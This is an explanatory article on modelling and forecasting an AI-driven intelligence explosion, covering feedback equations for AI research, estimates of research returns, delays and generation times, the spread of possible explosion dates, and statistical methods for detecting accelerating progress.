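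Hanson's blog post *Failed Singularity Model* describes one of Nordhaus's simulations, in which the number of workers stays constant and technology makes capital 10% more effective each year. The elasticity of substitution, which measures how readily one input can replace another, is 1.25. Any value above 1 means that capital's share of income grows as capital becomes more effective. That share rises slowly, and economic growth accelerates even though the pace of innovation never changes.

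The tests check for these effects: productivity growth should speed up, capital's share of income should rise towards 100%, and the prices of capital goods should fall ever faster. The forum summary *Are we approaching the singularity?* reports that productivity growth was slowing. Of the six predictions Hanson counted in Nordhaus's working paper, the data contradicted four and matched two. Futurism counted seven indicators, two of which pointed towards a singularity. Nordhaus concluded that a singularity was not near, meaning not before 2100.

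His tests are better evidence than a fitted date in one respect, because they can fail while growth still looks healthy. But they can detect only a singularity that builds gradually across the whole economy. The failed tests are much weaker evidence against an intelligence explosion, which could begin inside a few AI companies while national productivity figures barely moved.

The Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *Tracking the economic singularity* now covers a similar set of measures, including output, labour productivity, interest rates and a more detailed version of the capital share. The lab calculates how much of each dollar spent on a product pays for capital rather than labour across its entire supply chain. A product made without workers at any stage would score 100%. This measure could reveal an industry close to automating itself before the national average changed.

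### Curves that level off

Modis (2024), in *Links between Entropy, Complexity, and the Technological Singularity*, objected that the same history also fits a curve with no explosion. He used 28 milestones, from the Big Bang to the internet, which the futurist Ray Kurzweil had also used in arguing that a singularity was near. Modis gave each milestone a higher score the sooner the next one followed. He then fitted the scores with an exponential and with the rate of change of a logistic curve. A logistic curve is S-shaped and levels off, so its rate of change rises and then falls. The two fitted about equally well, except that the exponential was too high at the latest point.

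On the exponential curve, the next five milestones were due in 2009, 2015, 2018, 2020 and 2021. The gaps roughly halve, so infinitely many milestones would have arrived by about 2022. On the logistic curve, the next two are due in 2033 and 2078. Modis saw no milestone on the scale of the internet or nuclear energy in the years after 1995 and took this as support for the logistic curve.

The missing milestones count against that exponential. They support the logistic less strongly, because its first predicted milestone is not yet due. Both judgments also depend on who chooses the milestones. Someone who thinks recent AI systems belong on the list would say that Modis's logistic has already failed to predict one.

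His broader point survives, because early data contain almost no information about a ceiling. A logistic curve follows the equation

N′ = rN(1 − N/K),

where K is the ceiling and r the growth rate far below it. The only difference from exponential growth is the factor 1 − N/K. When N is 1% of the ceiling, growth is 1% slower than it would be with no ceiling at all. The level of the curve is also exactly 1% below that of the exponential it started out on. At 5% of the ceiling, both differences are 5%. Population estimates that scatter by 7% cannot reliably show a gap that small, but a quantity at 5% of its ceiling is less than four and a half doublings from reaching it at full speed.

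The same factor slows hyperbolic growth. Suppose the population in von Foerster's model had a ceiling of 100 billion. In 1960, at 3 billion, it would have grown 3% more slowly, at about 1.45% a year instead of 1.5%, a difference too small to detect in any census.

More than one curve can fit the same growth history well. Johansen and Sornette recount that Hanson fitted the history of world output with a sum of three exponentials, one for each of his eras of growth, which never becomes infinite at any date. He also got a reasonably straight line by plotting the same history as a power law that becomes infinite in 2050. A commenter on the forum version of *Modeling the Human Trajectory* saw little mystery in such a fit eventually failing, since this is "the natural fate of models of early growth of anything".

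### The latest date by which a model must fail

If growth has a known limit, an equation must fail even before its blow-up date. In von Foerster's formula, the annual growth rate is 0.99 divided by the number of years left before that date. If births cannot raise world population by more than about 4% a year, roughly the pace of the fastest-growing countries of the twentieth century, the formula had to fail by 2002. It had failed by about 1980, because families became smaller long before growth reached a biological limit.

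The limits on world output are less clear. The smooth curve to 2047 passes 30% growth a year in about 2041, and no one knows whether a heavily automated economy could grow that fast. Roodman points out that new inventions take time to spread, which rules out infinite output but not an enormous increase. In one of his simulations, the same kind of take-off used up natural resources and ended in a collapse.

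The date alone is not enough to predict whether growth will level off, settle into a steady exponential, collapse or jump to a faster pace. Roodman thinks AI is the most plausible cause of another jump. The likelihood of an AI-driven jump depends on how strongly improvements in AI speed up AI research, and economic history before 2019 contains very little evidence about that.

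## When AI that improves AI would produce runaway growth

Whether AI could set off another jump in growth depends on two opposing effects. Better AI systems add to the research effort behind the next ones, but each improvement may make further improvements harder to find. Economists weigh these effects with a standard equation, which Chan and colleagues used in September 2026 to illustrate how an intelligence explosion could unfold.

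### The feedback equation

Let A be the quality of AI software, which for this purpose means how much work it does with a given amount of computing power. Let E be the research effort that goes into improving it. The equation is

dA/dt = A^(1−β) E^λ.

Dividing both sides by A gives the growth rate:

(dA/dt)/A = E^λ / A^β.

Doubling the effort multiplies the growth rate of A by 2^λ. Each doubling of A divides that rate by 2^β, because researchers have already used up the easier ideas. If effort stayed fixed and β were 1, each doubling of A would take twice as long as the one before.

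The feedback starts when AI systems do the research themselves. A company with a fixed number of chips can run twice as many AI researchers if each one needs half as much computing power. Effort is then proportional to software quality, so E = kA. Putting kA in place of E gives

dA/dt = cA^(1+ε), with ε = λ − β and c = k^λ.

This is Sandberg's blow-up equation again, with φ equal to 1 + ε. Each doubling of A now multiplies the growth rate by 2^λ through the larger workforce and divides it by 2^β through the harder ideas, for a net factor of 2^ε. Each doubling therefore takes 2^−ε times as long as the last. If λ is greater than β, the doublings get shorter and A reaches infinity at a finite date. If the two are equal, growth is exponential. If λ is smaller, software keeps improving, but each doubling takes longer than the last.

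The returns ratio, r = λ/β, is a convenient summary because it exceeds 1 exactly when ε is positive. But r alone does not determine the speed. If software is growing at rate g when AI takes over the research, the time to blow-up is 1/(εg), so halving ε doubles that time.

In *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, Toby Ord of the University of Oxford uses r for the whole exponent, 1 + ε. The threshold is 1 under both definitions, but other values of r can differ between them.

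### Nine doublings in seventeen months

According to Li and colleagues, the central estimates behind Chan and colleagues' illustration are λ = 1.40 and β = 1.01, which give ε = 0.39 and r ≈ 1.39. The first doubling after full automation takes 4.5 months, and each later one takes about 0.76 times as long as the one before, so the second takes 3.4 months and the third 2.6.

Nine doublings take about seventeen months. By then the software is about 500 times better than at the start and is improving about eleven times as fast. A Chinese news report on the paper, *“AI教父”Hinton首篇RSI论文* by Dong Jing, describes this as making a year of today's progress in about five weeks.

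If the doubling times kept shortening forever, infinitely many doublings would fit into 19 months. Chan and colleagues expect physical limits to push r below 1 eventually, so they do not predict this.

The illustration also starts from full automation, which no company has reached. Anthropic reported that AI systems did 26% of its internal AI research work in August 2026 with only high-level supervision, according to *What If Automating AI R&D Triggers an Intelligence Explosion?*, a summary of the same paper by GovAI, an AI governance research organisation.

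The result is very sensitive to r. The table repeats the calculation for four values of r, keeping β at 1.01 and the first doubling at 4.5 months. None of the rows is a forecast. The lowest and highest values are the ends of a 90% credible interval that Chan and colleagues cite, a range with a 90% chance of containing the true value of r if the estimate's assumptions are right.

| r | Time for nine doublings | Length of the ninth doubling |
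|---|---|---|
| 0.727 | 98 months | 21 months |
| 1 | 40.5 months | 4.5 months |
| 1.386 | 17 months | 16 days |
| 2.094 | 8.4 months | 7 hours |

Across the interval, the time needed for the ninth doubling ranges from nearly two years, if progress slows greatly, to less than a working day. The shorter time is hard to believe for any process that includes training a large model.

### Estimates of r

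Researchers can estimate r from the past, when people did the research. If growth was steady, E^λ/A^β must have stayed constant, which is possible only if

r = (growth rate of A) / (growth rate of E).

In other words, r is the number of times software quality doubled for each doubling of research effort. If quality doubled every 12 months while effort doubled every 15 months, r was 1.25.

Dong reports that Chan and colleagues rely on historical data from three subfields of AI research, with central estimates of r from about 1.2 to 1.9. All are above 1, but each is highly uncertain. Li and colleagues fitted a bell-shaped curve on a logarithmic scale to the interval from 0.727 to 2.094, which gives r a 74% chance of exceeding 1. They chose the curve only as an illustration and warn that their calculation does not validate the interval.

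One reason for the uncertainty is that there is no agreed measure of research effort. The number of researchers, their total pay and the computing power they use can grow at different rates, and each would give a different r. Chan and colleagues describe the evidence as preliminary, mixed and in some cases indirect, according to the Spanish-language outlet Diario TI (*Un informe analiza los riesgos de que la IA acelere su propio desarrollo*).

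The λ of 1.40 looks suspiciously high. It means that doubling the workforce makes progress 2.6 times as fast. Ord explains that economists normally take λ to be at most 1, because researchers working at the same time duplicate one another's efforts and have to coordinate. If λ were 1 and β stayed at 1.01, r would be 0.99, which is too low for an explosion.

This is less damaging than it sounds, because steady-growth data determine only the ratio of λ to β. If λ is 1 and r is still 1.386, then β is about 0.72 and ε about 0.28. Software growth is still runaway, but nine doublings take 21 months instead of 17.

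### Ideas that get harder to find

In *Against the singularity hypothesis*, the philosopher David Thorstad (2024) says that supporters of an intelligence explosion have not justified the growth it requires. He defines the hypothesis as the claim that self-improving AI will quickly become orders of magnitude more intelligent than the average human. He argues that new ideas become harder to find in nearly every field because each discovery leaves fewer to be made.

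He gives examples from drug, agricultural and semiconductor research. In the 1950s, a billion dollars of drug research, adjusted for inflation, led to more than forty drugs approved by the US regulator, but by the 2000s it led to fewer than one. Between 1971 and 1991, developed countries raised their spending on agricultural research by more than 60%, yet growth in crop yields fell by 15%. The productivity of semiconductor research fell eighteen-fold between 1971 and 2014, and Moore's law continued only because companies put far more labour and money into it.

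These figures are good evidence that β is positive, which the feedback equation already allows for. They don't show that r is below 1, and the semiconductor example suggests it is above 1. At one doubling every two years, chip capacity doubled about 21 times between 1971 and 2014. If the pace held steady while research productivity fell eighteen-fold, research effort must have risen eighteen-fold, which is about 4.2 doublings. Dividing 21 by 4.2 gives an r of about 5.

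That figure is probably too high, because chip makers also used advances from other fields that their own research effort doesn't include. It still shows that ideas can get much harder to find while each doubling of effort produces several doublings of output. The crop figures are better evidence for Thorstad's argument, since growth slowed even though effort rose.

Thorstad also argues that extraordinary claims require extraordinary evidence, meaning that a claim with a low prior probability needs strong support. How much support an intelligence explosion needs then depends on the version. Thorstad argues against a very ambitious one, quoting Loosemore and Goertzel, who set a minimum of 100 to 1,000 times human intelligence. He rightly points out that growth would have to stay fast over that whole range. A high r in the past does not guarantee this.

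Chan and colleagues' illustration requires about 500-fold growth in A, which measures how efficiently AI does research rather than how intelligent it is. Ord therefore calls this kind of process an efficiency explosion. Having 500 times as many AI researchers of the same ability is different from having one that is 500 times as intelligent. So a person could accept Thorstad's doubts about superhuman minds and still think it quite likely that AI research will speed up tenfold. Ord sees models like Chan and colleagues' as something of a lower bound, because AI researchers could also work on making their successors more intelligent.

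A large burst of progress is also possible with r below 1. GovAI estimates that thousands of people now work on frontier AI research, and that automation could add the equivalent of millions. If effort rose a thousandfold and stayed there, the growth equation implies that software would have to improve by a factor of 1,000^r before its growth rate fell back to its old level. With r at 0.727, that is about 150-fold.

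Forethought made a similar argument in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*. It expects something like a century of technological progress in a decade once AI can meaningfully replace human researchers, even without a software feedback loop and even if companies stopped adding computing power. This would count as an intelligence explosion in the loose sense of years of progress in months, but it would fade by itself.

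### Computing power and other scarce inputs

The argument from E = kA to an explosion assumes that research requires only AI labour. But researchers also need chips to run the experiments that test their ideas, and the number of chips doesn't double whenever the software becomes twice as good.

A small change to the model shows how much this matters. Suppose effort is proportional to A^α instead of A, where α is the share of the work that improves with the software and the rest depends on something fixed. The growth rate is then proportional to A^(αλ−β), and progress accelerates only if

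r > 1/α.

If α is 0.7, the threshold rises to 1.43, just above Chan and colleagues' central value of 1.386. This version is still fairly favorable to runaway growth, because it assumes that extra AI researchers can partly make up for missing experiments. If they couldn't do so at all, the fixed supply of experiments would limit the pace of research, however many AI researchers there were.

Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* replies that past algorithmic improvements have made experiments and training runs more efficient, so better software can get more experiments out of the same chips. To the extent that this continues, α moves back towards 1. Forethought agrees that bottlenecks would slow AI progress, but finds plausible ways around them.

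History is a poor guide to α, because AI companies have hired researchers and bought chips at the same time. Ho and Whitfill argued for experiments instead in a November 2025 essay for the research organisation Epoch AI, *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*. An experiment could vary one input and hold the other fixed. For example, a company could give two similar teams the same research problem and the same number of researchers, but give one team ten times as much computing power. If the team with more computing power made hardly any more progress, computing power would be a weak bottleneck. If it made several times as much, a shortage of computing power would severely limit what a million AI researchers could achieve with today's chips. Such an experiment would still cover only today's methods and budgets.

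Tasks that only people can do limit the loop in the same way that a fixed supply of chips does. Cunningham and colleagues judged in September 2026 that current feedback loops are too weak to sustain themselves. But as AI systems take over more of the tasks, α rises and the threshold, 1/α, falls, so a company could cross it without any change in r.

Companies could also raise the threshold deliberately by diverting a growing share of their AI workforce from making AI more capable to other work, such as safety research. In Li and colleagues' model, this can prevent the explosion, while diverting a constant share only delays it. With Chan and colleagues' central values, keeping growth exponential would require the share to reach 47% when AI is ten times as capable as at the start and 85% when it is a thousand times as capable.

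### Several loops at once

AI researchers could improve other things besides software, such as chips. Davidson, Halperin and colleagues (2026) studied networks of such feedback loops in a National Bureau of Economic Research working paper, *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* Two loops that are each too weak to produce runaway growth alone may produce it together, because better software helps to design better chips and better chips run more of the software.

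In a simple version, AI research effort is proportional to software quality multiplied by hardware quality, and the same workforce improves both. If software has a returns ratio of r₁ and hardware has r₂, growth is steadily exponential when r₁ + r₂ = 1 and explosive when the sum is larger. With made-up values of 0.8 for software and 0.4 for hardware, the sum is 1.2, so growth explodes even though neither ratio reaches 1.

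So an estimate of r below 1 for software would not rule out an explosion in the wider system. It would probably rule out a very quick one, because making new chips requires factories, which are harder to copy than programs.

### Faster than exponential but never infinite

All the models so far use powers of A, and for them any growth faster than exponential ends in a blow-up. Ord shows that this comes from the choice of equation. In general, let dA/dt = f(A), where f(A) is always positive. Climbing a small distance dA takes a time of dA/f(A), so the time needed to climb from the starting level A₀ to infinity is

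t* = ∫ dA/f(A), taken from A₀ to infinity.

A blows up if this integral is finite. For f(A) = A², starting from A₀ = 1, the integral equals 1. For f(A) = A log A it is infinite, even though A log A also grows faster than A. In that case, the logarithm of A grows exponentially. If A went from 10 to 100 in the first year, it would reach 10,000 in the second and 100 million in the third, but it would stay finite in every later year.

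Ord thinks A log A is plausible if A is the number of AI researchers and each one becomes slightly more productive as the total grows, perhaps by learning from the others' work. He admits that this case is narrow, because growth can fall below A log A if ideas get even slightly harder to find.

Ord's second argument applies much more widely. The feedback equation is continuous, so in it, each improvement immediately makes the whole AI workforce better. In a real company, someone has to test the improvement and often train a new model before anyone benefits. Ord calls the time for one full turn of the loop the generation time.

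If the generation time can never fall below one week, only a finite number of turns can take place by any date. Each turn adds a finite amount to A, so A cannot become infinite, however large those amounts are. If every turn squared A, for example, A would grow from 10 to 10¹⁶ in four turns but would still be finite at every date.

A blow-up is possible only if the generation times shrink fast enough for infinitely many generations to fit into a finite time, as the doublings did in Yudkowsky's argument. The size of the gains then hardly matters, because A would become infinite even if each generation added only 1 to it.

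An observer who tracks only doubling times could easily miss this. In the squaring example, the first turn contains about 3.3 doublings, the second 6.6 and the third 13.3, so the average doubling time halves with every turn. Anyone who extended that trend would calculate a blow-up date, even though the generation time is constant and no blow-up occurs.

Generation times depend on what is being improved. Ord notes that an AI system could redesign its scaffold, the software through which it uses tools and plans its work, in seconds. Improving how a new model is trained from scratch takes months, and developing a successor to the machines that print today's most advanced chips might take decades. He expects the quickest loops to run out of improvements soon, because they change only a small part of the system, and he thinks it very unlikely that the generation times of the slower loops can shrink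 towards zero.

In his picture, therefore, growth starts at the pace of human research and accelerates as AI shortens the generation time. When the generation time can fall no further, growth settles into a much faster exponential, and it finally levels off near some ceiling. The feedback equation could fit the accelerating phase well without indicating when the exponential phase would begin.

### What a three-month delay does

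Li and colleagues worked out the effect of a fixed delay. In their model, an improvement helps the AI workforce only after a deployment time D, but it makes further ideas harder to find straight away. If B stands for A^β, the feedback equation simplifies to

dB/dt = C × B(t − D)^r,

where C is a constant and B(t − D) is the value of B one delay earlier. For the first D months, the right-hand side depends only on what happened before the start, so B stays finite. For the next D months it depends only on the first D months, and so on for ever. No value of r can produce a blow-up.

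If r exceeds 1, though, growth is still faster than exponential, because in the long run the logarithm of A is multiplied by r every D months. With r at 1.386 and a delay of three months, log A doubles about every 6.4 months. Software that had already improved a millionfold would reach a trillionfold total improvement about six months later. With a one-month delay, log A would double about every 2.1 months.

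Growth in the model takes some time to reach that pace. In a numerical solution using Chan and colleagues' central values, with no earlier progress to draw on, the first nine doublings take about 31 months, roughly twice as long as without the delay. A three-month delay therefore slows growth considerably in the early stages, when people would most want extra time, but it doesn't stop the acceleration.

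Li and colleagues' proof covers loops in which every improvement reaches the AI workforce after a delay. If some improvements reached it immediately, the result might not hold. Ord's argument suggests that every loop takes some time in practice.

### Measured returns and growth still to come

Ord argues that even if researchers measured AI's returns perfectly and found that r had exceeded 1 for the last five doublings, they still could not tell whether a blow-up was coming. A blow-up depends on whether an integral that runs to infinity is finite, and what happens over any finite stretch can't determine that. Returns could weaken at the next doubling, or a process with r below 1 so far could become explosive later if AI systems found a new approach to research.

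Rising growth rates don't settle whether growth will be runaway either. If a measure of AI grew by 10% in one month, 20% in the next and 30% in the third, a power-law equation would imply that it becomes infinite at a finite date. But Ord points out that the same figures also fit e^(0.05t²), with t in months, which keeps accelerating but is finite at every date. Near the threshold between the two, small measurement errors are enough to change the prediction.

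He concludes that returns above 1 are evidence for an explosion and returns below 1 are evidence against it, but that neither is strong evidence alone. He would also look at whether returns are rising or falling, and at how far and how quickly generation times can shrink.

The problem is less serious when forecasting a finite speed-up. Whether research will become ten times faster over the next nine doublings depends only on returns and generation times during those doublings. Evidence about the first two or three would help a lot if there were some reason to expect the next few to be similar. Ord adds that a tenfold speed-up, even with no acceleration afterwards, would produce a decade of progress each year and bring many of the same dangers.

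## How uncertain the date stays and how late the detection comes

Even if researchers knew r exactly, and it stayed above 1, they couldn't predict the date at which the feedback equation blows up, because discoveries arrive at irregular times. The equation leaves out this irregularity and treats progress as smooth. In their October 2026 preprint, Li and colleagues instead modeled progress as separate improvements that arrive at random, then worked out how widely the date would vary and how soon an observer could tell accelerating progress from steady progress.

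The preprint is new and has not been peer reviewed. Its results are theorems about a model, and its numbers come from Chan and colleagues' illustration, so none of the dates below is a forecast of real AI. The model also has no minimum generation time, and *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* argues that a real blow-up would require generation times to shrink rapidly towards zero. In this section, "explosion" therefore means the moment when the model reaches infinity and stops making sense.

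### Progress in random steps

In the model, each improvement multiplies software quality A by 1 + h, so h = 0.01 is a 1% improvement and h = 1 is a doubling. Improvements arrive at an average rate proportional to A^ε, where ε is again λ − β. Chan and colleagues' central values give ε = 0.39, so each doubling of A makes later improvements arrive 1.31 times as often.

The waits between improvements follow an exponential distribution, which means that the next improvement is equally likely at every moment, however long it has been since the last one. Radioactive decay works the same way. If the average wait is 4.5 months, one wait in ten is over within about two weeks and one in ten lasts more than ten months.

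To compare improvements of different sizes, Li and colleagues start every version of the model at the same pace, equivalent to one doubling in 4.5 months. At first, 1% improvements therefore arrive about every two days. The table assumes that the forecaster knows every parameter.

| Each improvement | Mean time to explosion, months | 5–95% range, months | Chance of explosion within a year |
|---|---|---|---|
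| 1% | 16.7 | 15.5–17.9 | practically zero |
| 10% | 17.0 | 13.4–21.0 | 0.7% |
| Doubling | 19.0 | 9.7–31.9 | 14% |
| Tenfold | 25.2 | 6.9–57.0 | 20% |

If each improvement is 1%, hundreds of random waits average out and the date is almost as definite as in the smooth equation. If each improvement is a doubling, the first wait takes nearly a quarter of the expected time and accounts for 42% of the variance. A slow first wait is enough to make the explosion late, whereas an early explosion needs several quick waits in a row, so the range for doublings extends 13 months above the mean but only 9 below it.

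The means differ because small improvements start to speed up research before the first doubling is complete, so the first doubling takes just under four months. If a doubling arrives as a single jump, research doesn't speed up until the jump happens. The last column also depends on how Li and colleagues matched the starting pace, so the finding that large improvements raise the chance of an early explosion is less secure than the finding that they widen the spread.

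Randomness does not move the threshold, which is still r = 1 whatever the size of the improvements.

Real improvements would vary in size, which makes the date harder to predict. Li and colleagues prove that, for a given starting rate and mean explosion time, the relative spread in explosion times is smallest when all improvements are the same size. With equal doublings, the standard deviation is 37% of the mean. It would be 49% for the same mean in a version they solve exactly, where most improvements are small and a few are very large.

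Most of these formulas for the date are older than the preprint. The same sum of shrinking random waits came up in studies of how computers regulate traffic on a shared network, and mathematicians have since examined it thoroughly. The main doubt about this part is therefore whether AI research resembles the model.

### Why the relative error never shrinks

As the explosion gets closer, the uncertainty in its forecast date shrinks when measured in months but stays a constant fraction of the time left.

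Each improvement shortens all later waits by the same factor, so the rest of the process is a scaled-down copy of the whole. This also holds between improvements, because the waits are exponentially distributed, which means the time already waited doesn't affect the time remaining. A forecaster who has waited three months for the next doubling should expect to wait as long from now as she expected to at the start.

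For doublings, the expected time to the explosion is always 4.22 times the expected wait for the next doubling, and the 5–95% range runs from 2.15 to 7.10 times that wait. After nine doublings, the expected wait has fallen from 4.5 months to about 12 days. The explosion is then 1.7 months away on average, with a range of 0.85 to 2.8 months. The range has narrowed from 22 months to 2, but its upper end is still 3.3 times its lower end. No forecasting method can remove this uncertainty, because it comes from events that haven't happened yet. Even the best forecast has a root-mean-square error of 37% of the expected time left.

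The forecast date also moves. At the start, a forecaster expects the explosion in month 19. If six months pass without a doubling, she still expects the explosion to be 19 months away, so her forecast slips to month 25. If a doubling then occurs, the forecast drops immediately to month 20.5. Someone following these revisions might conclude that she didn't know what she was doing, even though she had every parameter right.

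Johansen and Sornette tried to date a singularity more precisely by fitting oscillations that speed up as it approaches. The random model produces such oscillations in the average rate of improvements, but their relative size is only about 3 parts in 10¹⁵ if each improvement doubles the rate of later ones. They reach 11% only if each improvement multiplies that rate by ten. They also appear only when someone measures time backwards from the explosion, and an observer doesn't know that date beforehand.

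### Doubt about r and the infinite mean

Real forecasters don't know r, and this currently contributes much more to the uncertainty than the randomness of future discoveries does. Better measurements could reduce the uncertainty about r, but not the randomness.

Li and colleagues used the smooth equation, without random waits, to calculate the blow-up date for each value of r on their illustrative bell-shaped curve. Among values above 1, the median wait is 17.3 months, with a 15% chance of waiting more than five years and a 7.4% chance of waiting more than ten. The 5–95% range runs from about five months to almost fifteen years, whereas it was less than two and a half months wide when r was known and improvements were 1%.

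The long waits occur when r is just above 1, where ε is close to zero. A wait of more than five years requires an r between 1 and about 1.11, and current estimates are far too imprecise to show whether r falls in that range.

Although an explosion is certain in the model whenever r exceeds 1, these near-critical values also make the mean wait for it infinite. For long periods, the chance of waiting more than t months is about 8.7/t. The possibility of a wait between 10 and 20 years therefore adds about six months to the mean. A wait between 20 and 40 years is half as likely but twice as long, so it adds another six months. Each further doubling adds the same amount, so the total grows without limit.

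That infinity depends on r staying constant for centuries, which it would not. But it is still a good reason to distrust any "expected date" calculated by averaging over uncertain values of r, because the average depends mostly on how the forecaster treats a few very slow cases. The median and the chance of a long wait are more informative.

The median of 17.3 months applies only if r is above 1. If the forecaster includes the 26% chance that it is not, the time by which a blow-up has a 50% chance of having happened rises to about 27 months.

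### Telling acceleration from steady progress

An observer who can't predict the date might still notice the acceleration early. Li and colleagues set up a simple test of this. An observer records the waits between the first n improvements and then decides, once, between two explanations. Under steady progress, improvements keep arriving at the same average rate, which corresponds to r = 1. Under accelerating progress, each improvement raises the logarithm of the arrival rate by

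ℓ = ε log(1 + h),

where log is the natural logarithm. For 1% improvements ℓ is 0.0039, so each one makes the next arrive about 0.4% sooner on average. For doublings ℓ is 0.27.

The observer wants at most a 5% chance of calling steady progress accelerating, and at most a 5% chance of the opposite mistake. When ℓ is small, the number of improvements needed is approximately

n* ≈ 3.19 ℓ^(−2/3).

The exponent comes from how the evidence builds up. After k improvements, the logarithm of the arrival rate under acceleration differs by kℓ from its value under steady progress. The next wait then adds, on average, about (kℓ)²/2 to the evidence, which is the logarithm of how many times more probable the waits are under acceleration than under steady progress. Over n waits, this sums to about ℓ²n³/6. For 5% errors the total must reach about 5.4, so n³ must be proportional to 1/ℓ², and n to ℓ^(−2/3).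 The earliest waits add almost nothing, and about half of the evidence comes from the last fifth of the record.

If improvements are eight times smaller, the observer needs about four times as many of them. But at the same overall pace they arrive eight times as often, so the observer decides in roughly half the time. The exact results below follow this pattern, although the rule underestimates the number needed when improvements are large (for doublings, 7.6 instead of 9).

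| Each improvement | Improvements needed | Expected month of decision | Arrival rate by then | Mean time left, months | 5–95% range of time left, months |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 130 | 6.6 | 1.7 times the start | 10.1 | 9.4–10.8 |
| 10% | 30 | 11.4 | 3 times | 5.6 | 4.4–6.9 |
| Doubling | 9 | 17.3 | 11 times | 1.7 | 0.85–2.8 |
| Tenfold | 5 | 24.9 | 89 times | 0.3 | 0.08–0.64 |

With 1% improvements, the observer can decide when software is 3.6 times as good as at the start and most of the expected time is still left. With doublings, the software is already 512 times as good. Nine doublings is also the whole length of Chan and colleagues' illustration, so this observer would become 95% reliable only after the speed-up to about eleven times the starting pace had already happened. (The 17.3 months here matches the median in the previous part only by coincidence.)

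Accepting a higher chance of error lets the observer decide earlier, but not by much. If the observer tolerates a 20% chance of each error, the constant in the rule falls from 3.19 to 2.04. The observer would then need 83 improvements of 1% instead of 130, and would decide about two months earlier. With doublings, stopping at eight instead of nine raises the chance of error from 3.3% to 6.4% and saves about two weeks.

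The delay in the table is not caused by measuring progress only once per doubling. Suppose each doubling consists of seventy 1% improvements, and the observer sees only when each doubling is complete. Long and short waits within a doubling mostly cancel, so the time it takes varies by only about 12%. The second doubling should take about 4.5 months if progress is steady and about 3 months if it is accelerating. When the second doubling ends, around month 7, the observer could tell steady progress from accelerating progress with an error of roughly 5%, almost as early as someone who saw all the small improvements.

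Detection comes late when each doubling depends on a single lucky discovery. Whether AI progress is like that is therefore an important empirical question, but we cannot answer it with the model. Li and colleagues say that h has no direct counterpart in real data and that what counts as one improvement is a modelling choice.

### What a real observer would lack

Li and colleagues designed the test to favour the observer as much as possible. She knows the starting rate, the size of the step and when any acceleration would have begun. She sees every improvement as it arrives and makes only one decision. A real observer would have none of these advantages in full.

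If she didn't know the starting rate, she would have to estimate it from the same waits she uses to look for acceleration. Li and colleagues calculate that she might need about 1.59 times as many improvements, although they haven't proved this. If the factor holds, she would have about seven and a half months before the explosion instead of ten with 1% improvements, and about two weeks instead of seven with doublings.

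Not knowing the step ℓ is a more basic problem. For any fixed number of waits, some accelerations are so slight that the record looks almost exactly like steady progress. No test can reliably detect every acceleration, so the observer has to choose the smallest acceleration she wants to detect.

To detect every improvement, observers must agree on what counts as one. Li and colleagues illustrate the difficulty of counting with 722 mathematical manuscripts that OpenAI released on 6 October 2026, all produced by an internal model. The manuscripts fall into 372 families of related results, and OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts the next day after someone found a sign error. An observer could reasonably count 722, 719 or 372 new ideas and still not know whether any of them had helped to build a better AI system.

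Outsiders also tend to see improvements late. According to CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, AI companies often use new models in their own research before they release them. A constant delay in the public record would postpone detection by the same amount. If the delay varied, it would also distort the waits, which are the only evidence the test uses.

The single decision matters because a real monitor would check the data repeatedly. Rerunning a 5% test after every improvement creates many chances for a false alarm, so the overall false-alarm rate can end up far above 5%.

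No analysis of the same list of waits can do better than the table, but a real observer could also have evidence from inside the companies, which the model leaves out and the proof doesn't cover. GovAI wants auditors embedded in AI companies and rules requiring companies to report, among other things, how they allocate their research spending. If progress sped up while spending and staff stayed level, an auditor would have a reason beyond the release dates to suspect feedback.

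CSET is less optimistic about what new data can settle. Experts who disagree about automated AI research also disagree about how AI research works, so the same figures may fit several of their views. In the model, the observer chooses between two explanations, knowing that one is correct. In practice, someone who expects a plateau could accept that progress had sped up for a year and still expect it to stop. CSET concludes that an extreme intelligence explosion may be difficult both to detect in advance and to rule out.

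### Alarms when the start is unknown

Statisticians have worked for decades on detecting changes that begin at an unknown time, because factories regularly face this problem. A machine works normally until, at some unknown moment, it starts making faulty parts. Inspectors want to detect the change quickly without often stopping the line for false alarms.

In 1954 E. S. Page of the University of Cambridge proposed a method called CUSUM, short for cumulative sum. After each observation, the inspector calculates how many times more probable that observation is if the change has happened than if it hasn't, and adds the logarithm of this ratio to a running total. If the total falls below zero, she resets it to zero. When it reaches a threshold b, she raises the alarm. Without the reset, a long normal period would build up a large negative total, which the evidence of a later change would first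 have to cancel.

Suppose that improvements normally arrive every 10 days on average, and that the inspector wants to know if the rate doubles. Each wait of t days then adds

log 2 − t/10

to the total. A 3-day wait adds 0.39 and a 15-day wait subtracts 0.81. Any wait under about 7 days counts as evidence of a change. One short wait is weak evidence, but a run of them pushes the total towards the threshold.

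Raising the threshold makes false alarms rarer and detection slower. According to *Change Detection with the Kernel Cumulative Sum Algorithm* (2019), the average time to a false alarm is at least e^b observations, where b is the threshold. A threshold of log 100, or about 4.6, guarantees an average of at least 100 observations before a false alarm.

The remaining question is how fast any method could be. *Beyond boundaries* (2024), a review of the statistician Gary Lorden's work, explains why this is hard to define. If the only requirement is a minimum average time to a false alarm, no single method gives the shortest delay for every possible starting date. In 1971 Lorden therefore judged methods by their worst-case average delay. He showed that when false alarms are rare, this delay cannot be much shorter than

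log γ / D,

where γ is the average number of observations before a false alarm and D is the average evidence that each observation supplies after the change. *Quickest Detection of Hallucination Onset* (2026), which applies the result to text from language models, gives the intuition. To keep false alarms down to one in γ observations, the observer has to collect log γ units of evidence, and they arrive at D per observation.

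CUSUM reaches this limit as false alarms become very rare. George Moustakides later proved that CUSUM is exactly optimal by Lorden's standard, provided the observer knows the data's distribution before and after the change (described in Liang, Tartakovsky and Veeravalli, 2021, *Quickest Change Detection with Non-Stationary Post-Change Observations*).

For a doubling of the arrival rate, D is log 2 − 1/2 ≈ 0.193. If the observer accepts one false alarm per 100 improvements, the formula gives

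log 100 / 0.193 ≈ 24 improvements.

The formula's figure of 24 improvements is rough, and it overestimates the delay here. Liang and colleagues' full approximation subtracts a constant from log γ, which matters when γ is as small as 100. Solving the CUSUM equations for this example gives a delay of about 13 improvements if the observer sets the threshold for exactly one false alarm per 100 improvements. With the simpler threshold of log 100, the delay is close to 24, but false alarms come only about once in 800 improvements.

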